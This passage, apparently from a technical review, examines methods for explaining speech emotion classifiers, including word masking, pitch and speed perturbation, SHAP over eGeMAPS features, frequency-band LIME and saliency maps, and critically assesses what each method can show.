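A recent result on MSP-Podcast is consistent with an encoder supplying the words. In *Audio System One Model* (2026), a classifier built on the Whisper encoder reaches an F1 of 0.383 from sound alone, while an earlier version that also received the transcript reached 0.402. The transcript seems to add about two points, whereas it added up to 13 points to a small audio network in Pepino and colleagues' experiments. Whisper's vectors may already contain most of what the transcript would have contributed, or the version given the transcript may have made poor use of it. But the studies use different labels and measures, and the two versions of the newer system may differ in more than the transcript.

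## Masking words and altering the sound of a recording

A more direct test is to change one thing in a recording and run the trained classifier on it again. If silencing a word lowers the probability of "angry" from 0.9 to 0.3, the classifier was using something in that stretch of sound. The test needs no access to the model's internal states and, unlike accuracy scores and probes, gives evidence that the model uses a cue. However, almost any edit changes several properties of the speech at once.

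In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method that scores each word, as well as pitch, speed, noise and reverberation. An earlier version appeared as a 2023 preprint, and the software library ferret now includes the method. Most of their experiments use spoken commands, such as "Turn up the bedroom heat", in English and Italian. For emotion, they used 942 turns from session 1 of IEMOCAP and a public wav2vec 2.0 classifier already trained on that corpus.

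### Silencing one word at a time

Pastor and colleagues compute the word scores as follows:

1. WhisperX, an extension of Whisper, transcribes the recording and finds where each word begins and ends. Its word error rate was 15.8% on IEMOCAP, compared with 1.7% on the English commands.
2. For one word at a time, software sets the sound between those two points to zero. The recording keeps its length but has a silent gap where the word was. Cutting the word out would shorten the recording, which might itself affect the output.
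3. The classifier processes the recording with the gap.
4. The word's score is the drop in the probability of the class that the classifier originally chose.

As a formula:

r(xᵢ) = f(y = k | x) − f(y = k | x \ xᵢ)

Here f(y = k | x) is the probability of class k for the recording x, and x \ xᵢ is the recording with word i silenced. The score is positive if that stretch of sound supported the prediction and negative if it counted against it.

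This leave-one-out method can miss words that duplicate each other. If someone says "I hate it, I really hate it", silencing one "hate" leaves the other in place, so the probability may hardly change. Both words then score near zero even if the classifier depends heavily on them. Pastor and colleagues therefore also tried LIME, a general explanation method that silences 1,000 random combinations of words per recording and estimates each word's contribution from the results.

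### Altering pitch, speed, noise and reverberation

The other scores use the same subtraction, except that the software alters the whole recording and does so many times with different strengths.

| Property | Altered versions of each recording |
|---|---|
| Pitch | Lower or higher by 0.5 to 5 semitones, in steps of 0.5 |
| Speed | Duration cut to between 55% and 95% of the original, or extended to between 105% and 145%, in steps of 5 points |
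| Noise | White noise at 11 levels, from a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels (barely noticeable) to 0.1 (noise about as strong as the speech) |
| Reverberation | Five simulated rooms, from 3 to 7 metres along each side |

The score for a property p is the original probability minus the average probability over the t altered versions x̃₁ to x̃ₜ:

r(x, p) = f(y = k | x) − (1 ÷ t) · Σⱼ f(y = k | x̃ⱼ)

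The published paper writes this as the average of the individual drops, which gives the same number. It can range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a man says "They sold grandma's piano" and a classifier gives "angry" a probability of 0.70. (The sentence and the numbers are invented, with only four pitch shifts to keep the sums short.)

| Edit | Probability of "angry" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "They" silenced | 0.68 | 0.02 |
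| "sold" silenced | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "grandma's" silenced | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| "piano" silenced | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Pitch 4 semitones lower | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pitch 2 semitones lower | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Pitch 2 semitones higher | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Pitch 4 semitones higher | 0.90 | −0.20 |

The last column gives the scores for the words, and "sold" has the highest. The four altered pitches have an average probability of (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 4 = 0.70, so the score for pitch is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. Yet the classifier does depend on pitch, since every step up makes "angry" more probable. The score is zero because the decreases from lowering the pitch cancel the increases from raising it.

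Pastor and colleagues avoid this by reporting the two directions separately. In the example, lowering the pitch scores 0.15 and raising it scores −0.15, which shows that pitch matters and in which direction. Effects can still cancel within one direction. If a small rise made the man sound angrier and a large one made him sound less angry, the "up" score could again be close to zero. They also plot the effect of each edit as a heat map, which would show such a reversal. Averages over many recordings can also hide opposing effects, because raising the pitch might push a low voice towards one emotion and a high voice towards another.

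The scores also have a ceiling. Pastor and colleagues explain the class that the classifier chose, and its probability is often close to 1 before any editing. If the probability of "sad" is 0.98, an edit that makes the recording sound sadder can raise it by at most 0.02, while other edits can lower it by up to 0.98. For confident predictions, the scores therefore mostly measure how much an edit lowers the probability.

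### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Word scores are of little use unless they are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. Pastor and colleagues tested this with two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let r be the set of words with the highest scores:

comprehensiveness = f(y = k | x) − f(y = k | x \ r)

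sufficiency = f(y = k | x) − f(y = k | r)

The first measure is the drop in probability after removing the top words, so a high value is good. The second is the drop after removing all the other words, so a low value is good. Since both measures depend on how many words count as "top", DeYoung and colleagues average over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

In the example, one can use the top word and then the top two. Silencing "sold" lowers the probability of "angry" by 0.30. If silencing "sold" and "piano" together lowers it by 0.50, comprehensiveness is the average of the two drops, 0.40. Suppose that "sold" alone, surrounded by silence, gives "angry" a probability of 0.35, and that "sold" and "piano" together give 0.60. The drops from the original 0.70 are 0.35 and 0.10, so sufficiency, also an average, is 0.225.

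Neither measure means much without a comparison, so Pastor and colleagues also scored the words at random. On IEMOCAP they obtained the following averages:

| Word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, preprint | 0.508 | 0.311 |
| Random, preprint | 0.273 | 0.450 |
| Leave-one-out, published version | 0.507 | 0.310 |
| LIME, published version | 0.484 | 0.264 |
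| Random, published version | 0.274 | 0.454 |

Silencing the words that the method ranks highest lowers the probability nearly twice as much as silencing random words, so the ranking is not arbitrary. But the test is somewhat circular, because the method selects words whose silencing lowers the probability, and comprehensiveness measures that same effect. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge this connection. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

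The sufficiency figure for emotion, about 0.31, is also much worse than those for spoken commands, which range from 0.065 to 0.164 in the preprint. A few words are usually enough to identify a command, but keeping only a few words weakens an emotion prediction much more. This could be because emotional cues, such as tone of voice, extend over the whole sentence, or because the emotion classifier copes badly with isolated words surrounded by silence.

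Pastor and colleagues did not compute either measure for their pitch, speed, noise and reverberation scores, and they leave better ways of evaluating these scores to future work. In their user study, 35 people with some knowledge of machine learning rated word scores for commands, giving average ratings of 3.13 out of 4 for English and 3.37 for Italian. None of the questions concerned emotion, and such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A more plausible explanation can be less faithful. When DeYoung and colleagues explained a classifier of film reviews, the weights of its attention mechanism (the part that decides how much each word counts) agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked, but removing LIME's top words lowered the predicted probability more, by 0.187 compared with 0.129.

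### Results for happy and sad speech

The published version includes two IEMOCAP turns that the classifier labelled correctly. In the first, the speaker laughs while saying "It's really romantic". The second is "What am I gonna do, huh?" LIME produced the word scores for both turns.

| Edit | "It's really romantic" (happy) | "What am I gonna do, huh?" (sad) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | "really", 0.24 | "huh", 0.20 |
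| Faster | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Slower | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Pitch lower | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Pitch higher | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Reverberation | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.74 | 0.09 |

Pastor and colleagues find these results plausible, arguing that speaking rate matters in sad speech and that people associate high pitch with happiness. To check whether the two turns were typical, they averaged the effects of pitch and speed over 50 turns that the classifier had labelled "happy" and 50 that it had labelled "sad". Predictions for the happy turns were sensitive to both pitch and speed, especially to faster speech. Predictions for the sad turns were sensitive to speed but hardly to pitch. As one would expect, "sad" became slightly less probable when the pitch was raised and slightly more probable when it was lowered.

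The sad turn began with a probability of 0.98, and speeding it up lowered that by 0.97 on average. Even the mildest change, which made the recording only 5% shorter, must therefore have removed most of the probability. Slowing the speech down lowered it nearly as much, although a slow "What am I gonna do, huh?" should sound at least as sad as the original. A classifier that associated slow speech with sadness would respond differently to slower and faster versions.

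Similarly, lowering the happy turn's pitch by half a semitone reduced the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.329. Half a semitone is a change of about 3%, for example from 200 to 194 hertz, and a speaker's pitch varies much more than that within a single word. The classifier may be this sensitive to pitch, or it could be responding to faint traces the editing software leaves in the sound, which would explain why edits in opposite directions can have the same effect.

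### What disappears with a silenced word

The word scores can reflect both what a word means and how it was spoken, because silencing a word also removes its pitch, loudness and voice quality. Silencing "really" in the happy turn removes a word that adds emphasis, but perhaps also a burst of laughter or the highest pitch of the sentence. "Huh" received the highest score in the sad turn, and it has so little meaning of its own that its tone is an obvious alternative explanation.

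Actors in CREMA-D speak the same sentences in different emotions, so the words don't help a classifier trained on it recognize emotion. Silencing the loudest word of an angry recording could still lower the probability of "angry" considerably. The word would then have a high importance score even though the classifier did not use its meaning.

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, compared several ways of scoring parts of a recording and found them generally unreliable, except for altering whole words in tasks that depend on words. This supports using word scores for a spoken command such as "Turn up the bedroom heat". It doesn't necessarily support using them for emotion recognition, because researchers are still trying to find out whether that task depends on words.

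Pastor and colleagues leave out pauses and other stretches without words because they assume that these carry no meaning and do not affect the classification. The assumption is reasonable for commands, but in emotional speech a sigh before the first word or a laugh after the last may be the best clue in the recording, and the method would never silence it. Errors by WhisperX make this worse, since a misplaced word boundary can assign part of a sob to the neighbouring word.

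### Uniform shifts and the melody of speech

The pitch edits raise or lower the entire recording by the same number of semitones. This changes the average pitch but keeps the rises and falls, so a question still rises at the end. Average pitch depends more on who is speaking than on the emotion, so a good classifier should perhaps ignore the change. *MFCC based Enlargement of the Training Set for Emotion Recognition in Speech* (2014) assumes that changing the average pitch leaves the emotion intact if speed and pitch variation stay the same, and uses such shifts to create additional training examples.

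A low pitch score is therefore compatible with heavy use of intonation. To test for intonation, one has to change the melody itself. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) gives a simple formula for this:

new pitch = μ + α · (old pitch − μ)

Here μ is the mean pitch of the recording and α scales the deviations from it. If the pitch moves through 160, 200 and 240 hertz, setting α to 0.5 gives 180, 200 and 220. Setting it to 0 produces a monotone at 200 hertz, and values above 1 exaggerate the variation, but the mean stays the same. The same paper scales intensity around its mean in a similar way. Editing pitch like this would distinguish a classifier that uses average pitch from one that uses changes in pitch.

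A high pitch score is also ambiguous because the method Pastor and colleagues used to shift pitch moves the resonances of the vocal tract too. The Torchaudio function they used stretches the recording and then resamples it, so a voice shifted upward sounds as if it came from a smaller person. The resonances also distinguish vowels, so a large shift may make the words harder to recognise. PSOLA, an older technique, largely preserves the resonances. It cuts the waveform into individual cycles of the vocal folds and moves them closer together or further apart.

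The method leaves out loudness, although it is one of the main components of prosody and the easiest to edit. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech quality, changes only the level of a recording, multiplying the waveform by 10^(g ÷ 20) to change it by g decibels. For emotion, this edit has the same weakness as the uniform pitch shift, because it resembles moving the microphone. It may also have no effect, since many speech classifiers rescale every recording to a standard level before processing it. Changing the contrast between loud and quiet words would be more informative.

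### Noise, reverberation and the strength of an edit

Pastor and colleagues group noise and reverberation with pitch as "paralinguistic features", but both are channel conditions. Adding noise does not remove a vocal cue in the way that flattening the pitch does. It hides breathiness, quiet syllables and consonants all at once, so the resulting drop could come from the loss of either voice or words. The scores of 0.94 and 0.98 for reverberation show that this classifier would be unreliable in a room with bare walls. They reveal nothing about which cues it used in the original recording. (Pastor and colleagues count speed as a channel condition as well. It belongs with prosody, because speakers control it.)

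The scores also depend on which edits the researcher includes. Suppose that "They sold grandma's piano" has a probability of 0.65 with noise at 20 decibels, 0.40 at 10 and 0.15 at 1. The average is 0.40, and the score for noise is 0.30, the same as for the word "sold". Without the loudest noise, the average rises to 0.525 and the score for noise falls to 0.175, although the classifier and the score for "sold" haven't changed. Researchers therefore can't add up the word scores and the other scores to conclude that a prediction was, say, 60% due to words.

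The two versions of the paper show how large this effect can be. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", the word scores are identical in both, so the classifier and the recording were evidently the same. But the score for noise in recognising the location "bedroom" fell from 0.97 in the preprint to 0.60 in the published version, and the score for raising the pitch rose from 0 to 0.33.

Averages for all the English commands changed too. In the preprint, they ranged from 0.35 to 0.69 for noise, depending on which part of the command the classifier had to identify, and pitch hardly mattered, at 0.01 to 0.04. In the published version, they ranged from 0.21 to 0.43 for noise and from 0.04 to 0.12 for pitch. Noise mattered most in both versions. But nine of the 11 noise levels in the published version are severe, at 10 decibels or worse, whereas the pitch edits begin at a barely audible half semitone,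 so the order might well change with gentler noise. Neither version gives averages of this kind for emotion.

### Controls for the effects of editing

An edit may change a classifier's output simply because the recording no longer resembles anything in its training data. Natural speech seldom contains silent gaps with sharp edges or voices at nearly twice their normal speed. For masked words, comparing the scores with random ones addresses this problem, since random gaps are just as unnatural. For the other edits, the obvious control is to process a recording with the same software without changing the property of interest.

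*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), an experiment on perceived speech quality, uses software to multiply pitch or speed by factors between 0.5 and 2, including exactly 1. A factor of 1 leaves pitch and speed unchanged, so any change in the model's output comes from the software taking the speech apart and rebuilding it. If the sad IEMOCAP turn also lost most of its probability when processed this way, the cause would be the software rather than the speaking rate.

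*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), which studies pain rather than emotion, edits average pitch, pitch variability and speech rate separately. It sets the strength of each edit so that the target property changes by about one standard deviation, which makes the edits roughly comparable with each other, unlike those of Pastor and colleagues. It also includes unaltered reconstructions as controls, keeps the overall level constant for every edit except those to loudness, and measures unintended changes in other properties.

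These side effects are large. Raising the average pitch by one semitone changed the variability of jitter by 0.79 standard deviations. Speeding up the speech changed the speech rate by 0.78 standard deviations, but one of the loudness measures by 2.53. A researcher who ran only this edit and saw a different prediction would probably attribute the difference to speech rate, although loudness had changed about three times as much in standard deviations. Measuring the side effects shows which conclusions are unsafe, though it does not remove the effects.

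Another approach is to build recordings in which only one property carries the emotion. *Vocal emotion recognition* describes voices made by morphing, in which software blends an emotional recording with an average of the same speaker's recordings across all the emotions. Some versions take only the pitch contour from the emotional recording, and others take only the timbre. The speakers said meaningless words such as "molen" and "belam", so the words gave no clue to the emotion. The experimenters played these voices to human listeners, but the same method could be used to test a classifier.

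### Edits that add a cue

Most of the edits so far make a correct prediction wrong, which many kinds of edit can do. It is harder to produce a particular wrong answer by adding the cue that supposedly causes it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, did this for sarcasm, which, like emotion, depends on the relation between words and voice. They tested two audio language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on clips from English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy.

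Researchers first tried to remove the words by filtering out all sound above 300 hertz. This left a muffled hum that kept the pitch, rhythm and changes in loudness. In English, the character error rate of automatic transcription rose from 9% to 91%, which means few words can have survived. Given only this hum, Qwen3-Omni labelled almost nothing as sarcastic, and its F1 score was 22.2% in English and 14.3% in Mandarin.

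The model appears able to use prosody, because when it received a transcript along with the hum, the hum increased its false alarms about as much as the full recording did. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) describes a study by Chi and colleagues on spoken questions, in which models performed reasonably well on filtered speech. Chi and colleagues also flattened pitch and intensity so that mainly the words remained, and found that the models relied mostly on words when text was present. The filter removes more than the words, since much of what distinguishes a breathy voice from a tense one lies above 300 hertz.

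Chen and colleagues then looked for sincere clips that the models classified correctly from the transcript alone but misclassified as sarcastic when the sound was added. These clips tended to have higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than other sincere clips. To test whether these properties caused the errors, they used PSOLA to edit different sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8%, or about one and a half semitones, and lengthened the existing pauses, by about half in English. To keep the results natural, they used only values that occurred in the misclassified clips.

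After the edits, the models called between 34% and 61% of the sincere English clips sarcastic, depending on the model and on whether it received the full sound or only the hum. In Mandarin the range was 19% to 41%. The words had not changed, so the models were responding to the sound. But this response was a poor guide to sarcasm, since real sarcasm in the English corpus had lower pitch than sincere speech. A model can therefore make mistakes by relying on the voice as well as by relying on the words.

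The same edits misled Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in only 5% to 17% of cases. The smaller effect is not surprising, because Chen and colleagues had designed the edits around the errors of the Qwen models. When they did the reverse and gave misclassified clips the pitch and pauses of ordinary sincere speech, they corrected 30% to 56% of the errors.

This is better evidence than a drop in probability after a crude edit, but it probably overstates the effect. Because the first experiment used only clips that were initially classified correctly and the reverse experiment used only misclassified ones, any change in the answer could only be an error in the first and a correction in the second. Some borderline clips would have switched after any edit, and testing an unaltered reconstruction of each clip would show how many. Chen and colleagues also changed pitch and pauses together, so their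 results don't show how much each contributed. Their pitch edit, like that of Pastor and colleagues, raised the whole voice without changing its melody.

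## Scoring pitch, loudness and voice quality as features

Editing the pitch of a recording usually changes other properties of the sound too. This is less of a problem when a classifier receives a list of measurements, because a researcher can change the number for pitch without changing the one for loudness. Some explanations therefore rank named features such as pitch or jitter. Others rank regions of a spectrogram, an image that plots time against frequency and shows energy as brightness. Researchers have mostly applied both kinds of explanation to classifiers that had little chance to learn from words, so the results are better evidence of which parts of the voice matter than of whether the voice matters more than the words.

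### The eGeMAPS features

The most widely used short list of features is eGeMAPS, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues proposed it in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* (2016), after a meeting of voice and speech scientists in Geneva. They looked for features that reflect physiological changes in the voice, had worked well in earlier studies and made theoretical sense.

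The program openSMILE measures 25 properties of the sound and summarises each by its mean and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Pitch and loudness get eight more statistics each, such as percentiles and the steepness of rises and falls. Additional spectral averages and a few timing measures bring the total to 88 numbers per recording.

Five of the 25 properties measure voice quality: jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio, H1–H2 and H1–A3. The last two compare the levels of harmonics, the multiples of the fundamental frequency that make up a voiced sound. H1–H2 is the level of the first harmonic minus that of the second. H1–A3 is the level of the first harmonic minus that of the strongest harmonic near the third formant (the third resonance of the vocal tract). Both values are high in a breathy voice, which has a strong first harmonic and weak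 high ones, and low in a creaky voice.

| Group in eGeMAPS | Properties | Measures of voice quality |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Pitch, jitter, frequency and bandwidth of three formants | Jitter |
| Energy and amplitude | Loudness, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio | Shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio |
| Spectral | Balance between low and high frequencies, formant energies, H1–H2, H1–A3, four mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, change between frames | H1–H2, H1–A3 |
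| Temporal | Loudness peaks per second, length and number of voiced stretches, length of unvoiced stretches | None |

Voice quality is thus spread over three groups, so ranking the groups cannot show how important it is. The 2026 paper *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* likewise notes that these engineering categories do not fully match how clinicians describe speech production.

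Like other lists of averages, eGeMAPS contains very little information about the words. Eyben and colleagues also kept only the first four cepstral coefficients, because the higher ones presumably matter more for identifying speech sounds.

eGeMAPS works well despite its small size. Averaged over five corpora, a support vector machine with these 88 features separated high from low arousal with a UA of 79.7%, compared with 78.0% for the 6,373 features of ComParE. In separating positive from negative valence, eGeMAPS reached 66.4% and ComParE 67.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The larger sets did better when Eyben and colleagues chose the best classifier settings for each set and corpus. On the seven emotions of EmoDB, for example, ComParE reached 86.0% and eGeMAPS 81.1%.

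### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations* (2023) explains the analogy: the model is the game, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

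Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when it is given only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that average from adding feature i to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

With two features there are only two orders. Imagine a classifier that receives pitch and loudness and gives "angry" these probabilities for one recording (the numbers are invented):

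| Known features | Probability of "angry" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Pitch | 0.50 |
| Loudness | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Pitch adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after loudness, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Loudness adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after pitch, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.60, which is the difference between knowing both features and knowing neither.

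The 88 features of eGeMAPS form more than 10²⁶ subsets, so software has to approximate the Shapley values. The usual tool is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Most classifiers also need a value for every feature, so when pitch is left out, SHAP typically substitutes pitches from other recordings and averages the outputs. This can create combinations that no voice would produce, such as the loudness of a shout with the harmonics-to-noise ratio of a whisper, and the classifier's outputs for these combinations affect the scores.

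### Credit among correlated features

Many acoustic features measure nearly the same thing, and a classifier can divide its reliance among them in different ways without changing a single prediction. Take two measures of loudness, A and B, that have identical values in every recording. One linear classifier multiplies A by 1.0 and ignores B. Another multiplies each by 0.5. Both multiply jitter by 0.8. For a recording one unit above average on everything, SHAP gives the following scores:

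| Feature | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Loudness B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jitter | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Loudness is at the top of the first ranking and jitter is at the top of the second, although the two classifiers always agree. Even in the first ranking, someone who reads only the score for B would conclude that loudness doesn't matter.

To reduce the sharing of credit between correlated features, *Interpretable Singing Emotion Recognition Using Acoustic and Vocal Technique Features* (2026) removes features that correlate above 0.9 with another before computing SHAP values. The kept feature then represents the whole correlated group, so its name can mislead. *Unveiling Hidden Factors* (2024) computes Shapley values for principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the original features. This avoids most of the sharing, but a mixture of pitch,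 energy and spectral shape is hard to interpret.

Kaloga and Kodrasi (2025), in *Towards interpretable emotion recognition*, combined results from many classifiers and corpora instead. They reasoned that two features with the same information should get similar scores if the experiment is repeated often enough. They trained four kinds of classifier on ComParE features from six corpora in French, Italian, German and English, each time with several splits by speaker. They then took the median importance score for each feature, using the classifiers' built-in scores rather than SHAP values.

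On every corpus, the top 6% of the combined ranking matched the accuracy of the full feature set. Rankings from individual classifiers did so on only three. The six lists of top features contained 2,282 entries, of which 1,687 were different features, so the corpora had few exact measurements in common. The underlying properties overlapped more. Pitch appeared most often, and a measure of perceived loudness was also near the top. Sixteen properties accounted for half of all entries.

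This is better evidence than a SHAP ranking from one classifier, but it applies to the features a classifier needs, and a feature can still rank high for an uninteresting reason. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech, found that the most important eGeMAPS features were related to loudness, which may reflect the recording set-up. The rankings also changed considerably when the classifiers received only the first second of speech, or only silence. This is less of a risk in emotion corpora that use the same equipment for every emotion, but loudness is an unreliable cue when recordings come from different sources.

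Feature rankings may also differ between groups of speakers. *Informative Speech Features based on Emotion Classes and Gender* (2024) reports that some features are more informative for particular emotions in one gender than in the other. In its experiments, cutting the input by 98% on average caused no significant loss of accuracy, which also suggests that the features overlap a lot.

### EmoLIME and frequency bands

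Classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0 take in the waveform and have no input for pitch or jitter. LIME can explain them anyway, because it only needs parts of the sound that software can remove. The previous section's experiments removed words. Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das (2025), in *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift*, removed frequency bands, in a method they call EmoLIME:

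1. Software divides the sound between 0 and 8,000 hertz into eight bands, each 1,000 hertz wide.
2. It makes many versions of the recording, each without a random selection of bands, and the classifier processes them all.
3. A simple linear model learns to predict the classifier's output from a list of eight ones and zeros that records which bands are present.
4. The linear model's weight for a band becomes that band's score.

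The linear model minimises

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered recording, z′ its list of ones and zeros, f the classifier's output and g the linear model's prediction. The factor π(z) makes versions close to the original count more. If removing the lowest band always reduced the probability of "angry" by 0.3, whatever else was missing, its weight would be about 0.3.

Hjuler and colleagues compared two support vector classifiers, one trained on hand-made ComParE features and one on the last layer of wav2vec 2.0. They used happy, angry, sad and neutral speech from EmoDB, RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, and explained the classifications of ten correctly classified recordings per emotion and corpus. With wav2vec 2.0, frequency bands below 3,000 hertz contributed most to classifying speech as angry or sad. In examples from EmoDB, higher bands mattered more for a happy sentence and lower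 bands for an angry one. The ComParE classifier showed no such pattern.

The wav2vec 2.0 result is about frequency bands, which are not the same as pitch. Hjuler and colleagues see it as matching the human intuition that low pitch goes with anger and sadness and high pitch with happiness. But by their own figures, the fundamental frequency lies between 90 and 255 hertz for most adults, entirely within the lowest band. The higher bands contain overtones and the noise of consonants. The intuition about anger is also doubtful, since Geng and colleagues measured a higher pitch in angry speech than in neutral speech.

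The bands also don't separate the voice from the words. The lowest one contains the pitch and most of the first formant, which helps listeners tell "ee" from "ah". The next two contain much of the second formant, which also helps identify the vowel. Removing any of them damages both tone and vowels, so a high score on IEMOCAP could reflect either.

Looking at speech sounds instead of bands leads to the same difficulty. In *Empirical Interpretation of Speech Emotion Perception with Attention Based Model*, Jalal, Milner and Hain (2020) matched the attention weights of IEMOCAP classifiers with the sounds in the recordings and found that vowels mattered more than consonants. Vowels carry most of the pitch and voice quality, but they also help identify the words.

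Hjuler and colleagues tested EmoLIME's stability by comparing sets of band scores statistically. They found no significant difference in 8 of 12 comparisons between the two classifiers on the same corpus, compared with only 9 of 24 comparisons between corpora with the same classifier. They conclude that the explanations are more robust across models than across datasets.

With ten recordings per set, though, the test could easily miss real differences. The agreement between the classifiers may also mean that the method is not sensitive enough, since one classifier receives ComParE statistics and the other receives vectors that may represent words. Eight wide bands may be too coarse to show the difference. The differences between corpora could equally be genuine, since the recordings vary in language, microphone and acting style.

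### Predicting eGeMAPS features from WavLM

SHAP can rank the numbers inside an encoder's vector, but knowing that number 417 matters is of little use to anyone. Dixit, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning Embeddings for Speech Emotion Recognition*, tried to translate such rankings into acoustic terms. They used RAVDESS and SAVEE and treated each emotion separately:

1. WavLM turns each recording into 1,024 numbers, averaged over time. A logistic regression learns to separate one emotion, such as anger, from neutral speech.
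2. SHAP ranks the 1,024 numbers. Dixit and colleagues keep the smallest top group that gives the best F1, which contains between 20 and 130 numbers.
3. A linear model predicts each eGeMAPS feature, once from all 1,024 numbers and once from the top group.
4. A formula compares the two prediction errors.

They call the result the information increase:

information increase = (RMSE_all ÷ RMSE_top) × (1 ÷ RMSE_top)

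RMSE is the root-mean-square error, the typical size of a prediction's error. The first factor is high if the top group predicts the feature better than the full vector does. The second lowers the score of features that the top group predicts badly. If loudness is easier to predict from the numbers that matter for anger than from the full vector, Dixit and colleagues infer that loudness matters for anger.

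Energy features had the highest median score, followed by frequency, spectral and temporal features, and this order generally held for all the emotions in both corpora. The SHAP ranking for a classifier trained directly on eGeMAPS varied more between emotions. For example, energy features ranked highest for anger and temporal features for disgust.

The order depends partly on the formula, which gives higher scores to features that are easy to predict from WavLM in general. Loudness may be one of them. Suppose the error for one feature is 0.5 from either set of numbers. Its score is 1 × 2 = 2, although the top group brings no improvement. Another feature's error falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but its score is only 1.125 × 1.25, or about 1.4. Dixit and colleagues attribute the low rank of the temporal features to averaging over time, which discards much of the timing.

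The method shows what information the important numbers in the vector contain, so it is more specific than an ordinary probe of the whole vector. It does not test whether changing an acoustic feature changes the prediction. Dixit and colleagues also warn that the classifier may be using information outside eGeMAPS, and words are an obvious candidate.

RAVDESS uses the same sentences for every emotion, so a classifier cannot identify the emotion from the words. SAVEE controls for words only in part. Chakrabarty, Bishwas and Chatterjee (2025), in *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition*, explain that SAVEE's speakers recorded 15 sentences per emotion, some of them specific to that emotion. Using WavLM instead of eGeMAPS raised the F1 for disgust from 62.4% to 98.8% on SAVEE, and from 89.1% to 99.1% on RAVDESS. WavLM may represent disgusted voices better,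 or it may recognise some of SAVEE's sentences. We cannot tell which from the gain alone, because no eGeMAPS feature represents a word.

### Saliency maps and features people can interpret

A saliency map colours each part of a spectrogram or waveform by its importance to the prediction. Such maps are hard to interpret. Elsayed (2026), in *Explainable Lightweight Compact Deep Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained a small network on SAVEE spectrograms and applied Grad-CAM, which draws the map from the output's sensitivity to the network's last convolutional layer. The strongest activations lay at low to middle frequencies during expressive speech. Elsayed concludes that the network uses meaningful emotional cues rather than spurious ones. But that region contains most of the energy in speech, as well as the formants that identify vowels, so a network that recognised words might produce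 a similar map.

Elsayed reports 96.875% accuracy on a held-out speaker. That would be 116.25 of the speaker's 120 recordings, which is not a whole number, so the test must have covered a different set.

Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond saliency*, tried to make the maps more informative by measuring the sound in their brightest parts. Their main network reached 63% accuracy on the six emotions of CREMA-D. They drew maps using occlusion, which masks patches of the spectrogram and records the drop in probability, and concept relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers. They then measured loudness, pitch, jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio and spectral slope in the five most important 0.15-second windows of each map.

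The windows that relevance propagation marked as important averaged 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness) in angry speech and 0.19 in sad speech. Angry speech is louder anyway, so it is more useful to compare these windows with the complete recording. In angry recordings, the important windows were 0.43 sones louder than the recordings as a whole, but their pitch was lower and their shimmer was no different. This gives some support for loudness as a cue to anger, but it is weaker evidence than an edit to loudness would be, since vowels are also louder than most consonants.

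The two kinds of map sometimes differed. In neutral speech, the average pitch of the important windows was 14.6 semitones above the reference of 27.5 hertz with one method and 4.6 with the other. Some of the values are too low to be real pitches. The average for sad speech, 3.8 semitones, is about 34 hertz, far below a normal speaking voice. This is probably because openSMILE outputs zero where the vocal folds do not vibrate, and the averages include these zeros. Nasr and colleagues interpret a low harmonics-to-noise ratio in the sad windows as breathiness, but the ratio may be low only because many of those windows contained silence or voiceless consonants.

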